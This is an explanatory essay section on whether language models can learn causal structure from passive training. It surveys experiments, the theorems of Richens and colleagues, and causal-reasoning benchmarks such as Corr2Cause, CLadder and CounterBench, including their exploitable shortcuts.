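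Reports of experiments make causal direction matter to the loss. Suppose that A causes B, and that some records say someone set B to 1. A predictor that treats this like observing B = 1 gives A = 1 a probability of 0.8, but the correct probability is 0.5 because setting B does not change A. Its expected loss on A is 1.32 bits instead of 1, so it can reach the minimum loss only by distinguishing setting B from observing it. But if only one record in 1,000 reports an experiment, this mistake raises the average loss by just 0.0003 bits per record.

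To test whether a model could learn from such data, Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict an expert's actions, much as a language model predicts tokens. In each episode, five variables affected one another in a new way. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the intervention that would maximize a particular variable.

The training data contained no system in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, the model ran its own experiments on systems where changing D was the main way to influence E. It still came close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the best ones than to those of simpler strategies, such as relying on correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value. The model had therefore learned a way to discover causes and could apply it to a causal link it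 had never encountered.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla without any fine-tuning. They described a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the player earns a reward for choosing an object that is unique in one of these features. To find out which feature matters, the player changes objects and checks whether the changed objects earn a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could solve games that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features.

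Explanations helped in another experiment, where the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the models could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Models that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape. Ordinary writing is full of explanations, so learning to predict it might similarly help a language model separate causes that always occur together.

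These experiments are strong evidence that passive training can go beyond association. They are weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining does so, because the systems were small and the experts chose informative experiments. The models could also intervene during the test, which a language model predicting the next sentence of a story cannot do.

### What adaptable agents must have learned

Two sets of theorems concern what we can infer from successful behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose decision, such as a prediction or a diagnosis, doesn't affect the outcome. Someone intervenes on the environment, and the agent knows which intervention took place. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent still decides optimally under a large class of interventions on all the variables, we can almost always work out the causal structure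 of everything that affects its success from its decisions.

The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent has to guess A. With probability q, someone sets A to 0; otherwise, they set B to 1. If B causes A, then A equals 1 with probability 0.8 · (1 − q), so the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when q passes 0.375. If A causes B, setting B does not affect A, and the best guess is 0 for any q above zero. An observer can therefore use the point where the guess changes to tell whether B affects A and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal structure that may leave out weak causes.

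Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If an agent can handle goals with up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine P with an error of at most

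√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate goals can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about P. The result assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops this assumption.

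Even a perfect estimate of P may leave some causes unknown, because when two variables change in the same step, P is usually compatible with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Neither result shows that a model with a low pretraining loss has learned causal structure. The 2024 theorem requires good decisions after every intervention in the class, whereas pretraining loss is an average over one fixed distribution that may include few or none of those interventions.

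The 2025 theorem derives a predictive model from an agent's choices. A language model already makes predictions, and the dispute is over whether its predictions of text depend on a model of the world the text describes.

Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives a model an incentive to learn causes, but they add that this is not sufficient, because the training data may not determine what the causes are. Their theorem would be more relevant to a language model if the training corpus described many different interventions on the same system and the model predicted the result of each one well.

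### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) agree that text can help a model answer questions about interventions, but deny that this makes the model causal. One of their examples is that air gets colder with altitude. Someone could discover this by analysing measurements from many places, or read it on Wikipedia. A language model trained on the Wikipedia article can correctly answer that a thermometer carried up a mountain would show a lower temperature. In their view, the model has learned only a correlation between a question and a published causal fact.

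Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact appeared in its training data and giving that answer minimised its training error. This is close to Branwen's worry that a model could keep lowering its loss by absorbing facts. They accept that tracing the relevant facts in the training data to prove the conjecture would be extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer.

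On 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 was right 45% of the time. It answered all of them correctly when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 needed no examples, but some of the questions had been public before its training. On six related questions with the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six right.

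GPT-4 couldn't have read that one invented thing causes another, so recalling causal facts does not explain this result. It may have learned from other texts that causes form chains. This rule is general but simple, and GPT-4 could follow it without modeling any physical process.

*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) tests how much models rely on recall by comparing the answers of two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, with how often each causal relation appears in their training data. The models get some frequently mentioned relations wrong, possibly because other statements in the data reverse cause and effect. The paper also cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations in events after January 2022 than in earlier events, as we would expect if they partly rely on memory.

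### Inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems that list correlations between variables and ask whether a causal claim follows. The variables are abstract, so a model has no causal facts to recall. Suppose A, B and C are the only variables, and A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. A and B would normally correlate if C caused both, or if one of them caused C and C caused the other. That leaves only the possibility that A and B both cause C. So observing a third variable can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when observing two does not.

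According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), early language models scored close to chance on Corr2Cause. Fine-tuning helped, but the models failed again when researchers changed the variable names or the wording, which suggests that they had learned surface cues.

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) divides each problem into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal structure. This improved the results of five models, even with new variable names and paraphrased questions, so the models could carry out much of the inference when given the method. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) also divides the task into stages, and examines which reasoning steps give o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 an advantage over conventional models. Both have had reinforcement learning to improve their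 reasoning, so this advantage can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

In other problems, the model gets all the causal rules and has to identify what caused a particular event. In an example from *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), C leads to D, which leads to E. A would lead to E by another route, but C blocks that route. If A and C both occur, C is the cause of E, even though E would also have occurred without C. On 25 such problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave 14 fully correct answers and o3-mini gave 2. The test is small and scores answers by one definition of a cause, and newer models may do better.

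### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, has questions at all three of Pearl's levels. A program calculates the answers from causal graphs and then translates the questions into ordinary English, as *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains. The original set had about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. According to *Caliper* (2026), GPT-4 originally scored 62% and LLaMA-1 scored 44%. This difference could mean that larger models are better at causal inference or that they make better use of familiar wording.

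Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and tested newer models. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the first probabilities it mentions and phrases like "less likely":

| System | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
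|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | – |

The random forest does well because the program leaves patterns in the questions. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording contains a negation.

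Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that CLadder rarely requires the graph, but it doesn't show whether the models would use one if they needed it. When the researchers removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Knowledge of the topic may account for some of this, because the program often gives the same story the same direction of effect.

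The newer models may have seen CLadder questions in training, which could raise their scores considerably. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% at first, but all scored above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. Jin and colleagues replaced the variable names with nonsense words and found almost no change in performance, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts based on the numbers or the wording of the questions.

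Success on CLadder also didn't carry over to CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variables. All the commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench seems to have shortcuts too. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have lowered the language models' scores.

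### Causal ability and pretraining loss

No published study seems to compare causal ability with pretraining loss. If the correspondence assumed by Lourie and colleagues also holds for causal inference, models with the same training data and equal loss should do about equally well on new causal problems, but this is a conjecture.

The CLadder scores can't test it, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' losses and GPT-5.2 gained 15 points just from reasoning before it answered.

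Researchers could instead test public checkpoints with minimal pairs, in which one text reports a change and the other says that someone caused it. For example, one text would say that the light in a freezer had gone out, and the other that someone had unscrewed the bulb. "Melted" should become more likely only after the first, because the light going out could mean that the power had failed. If the texts described an invented machine and explained how it worked, a model would have to infer the answer rather than recall it. Researchers could then plot each checkpoint's accuracy against its loss.
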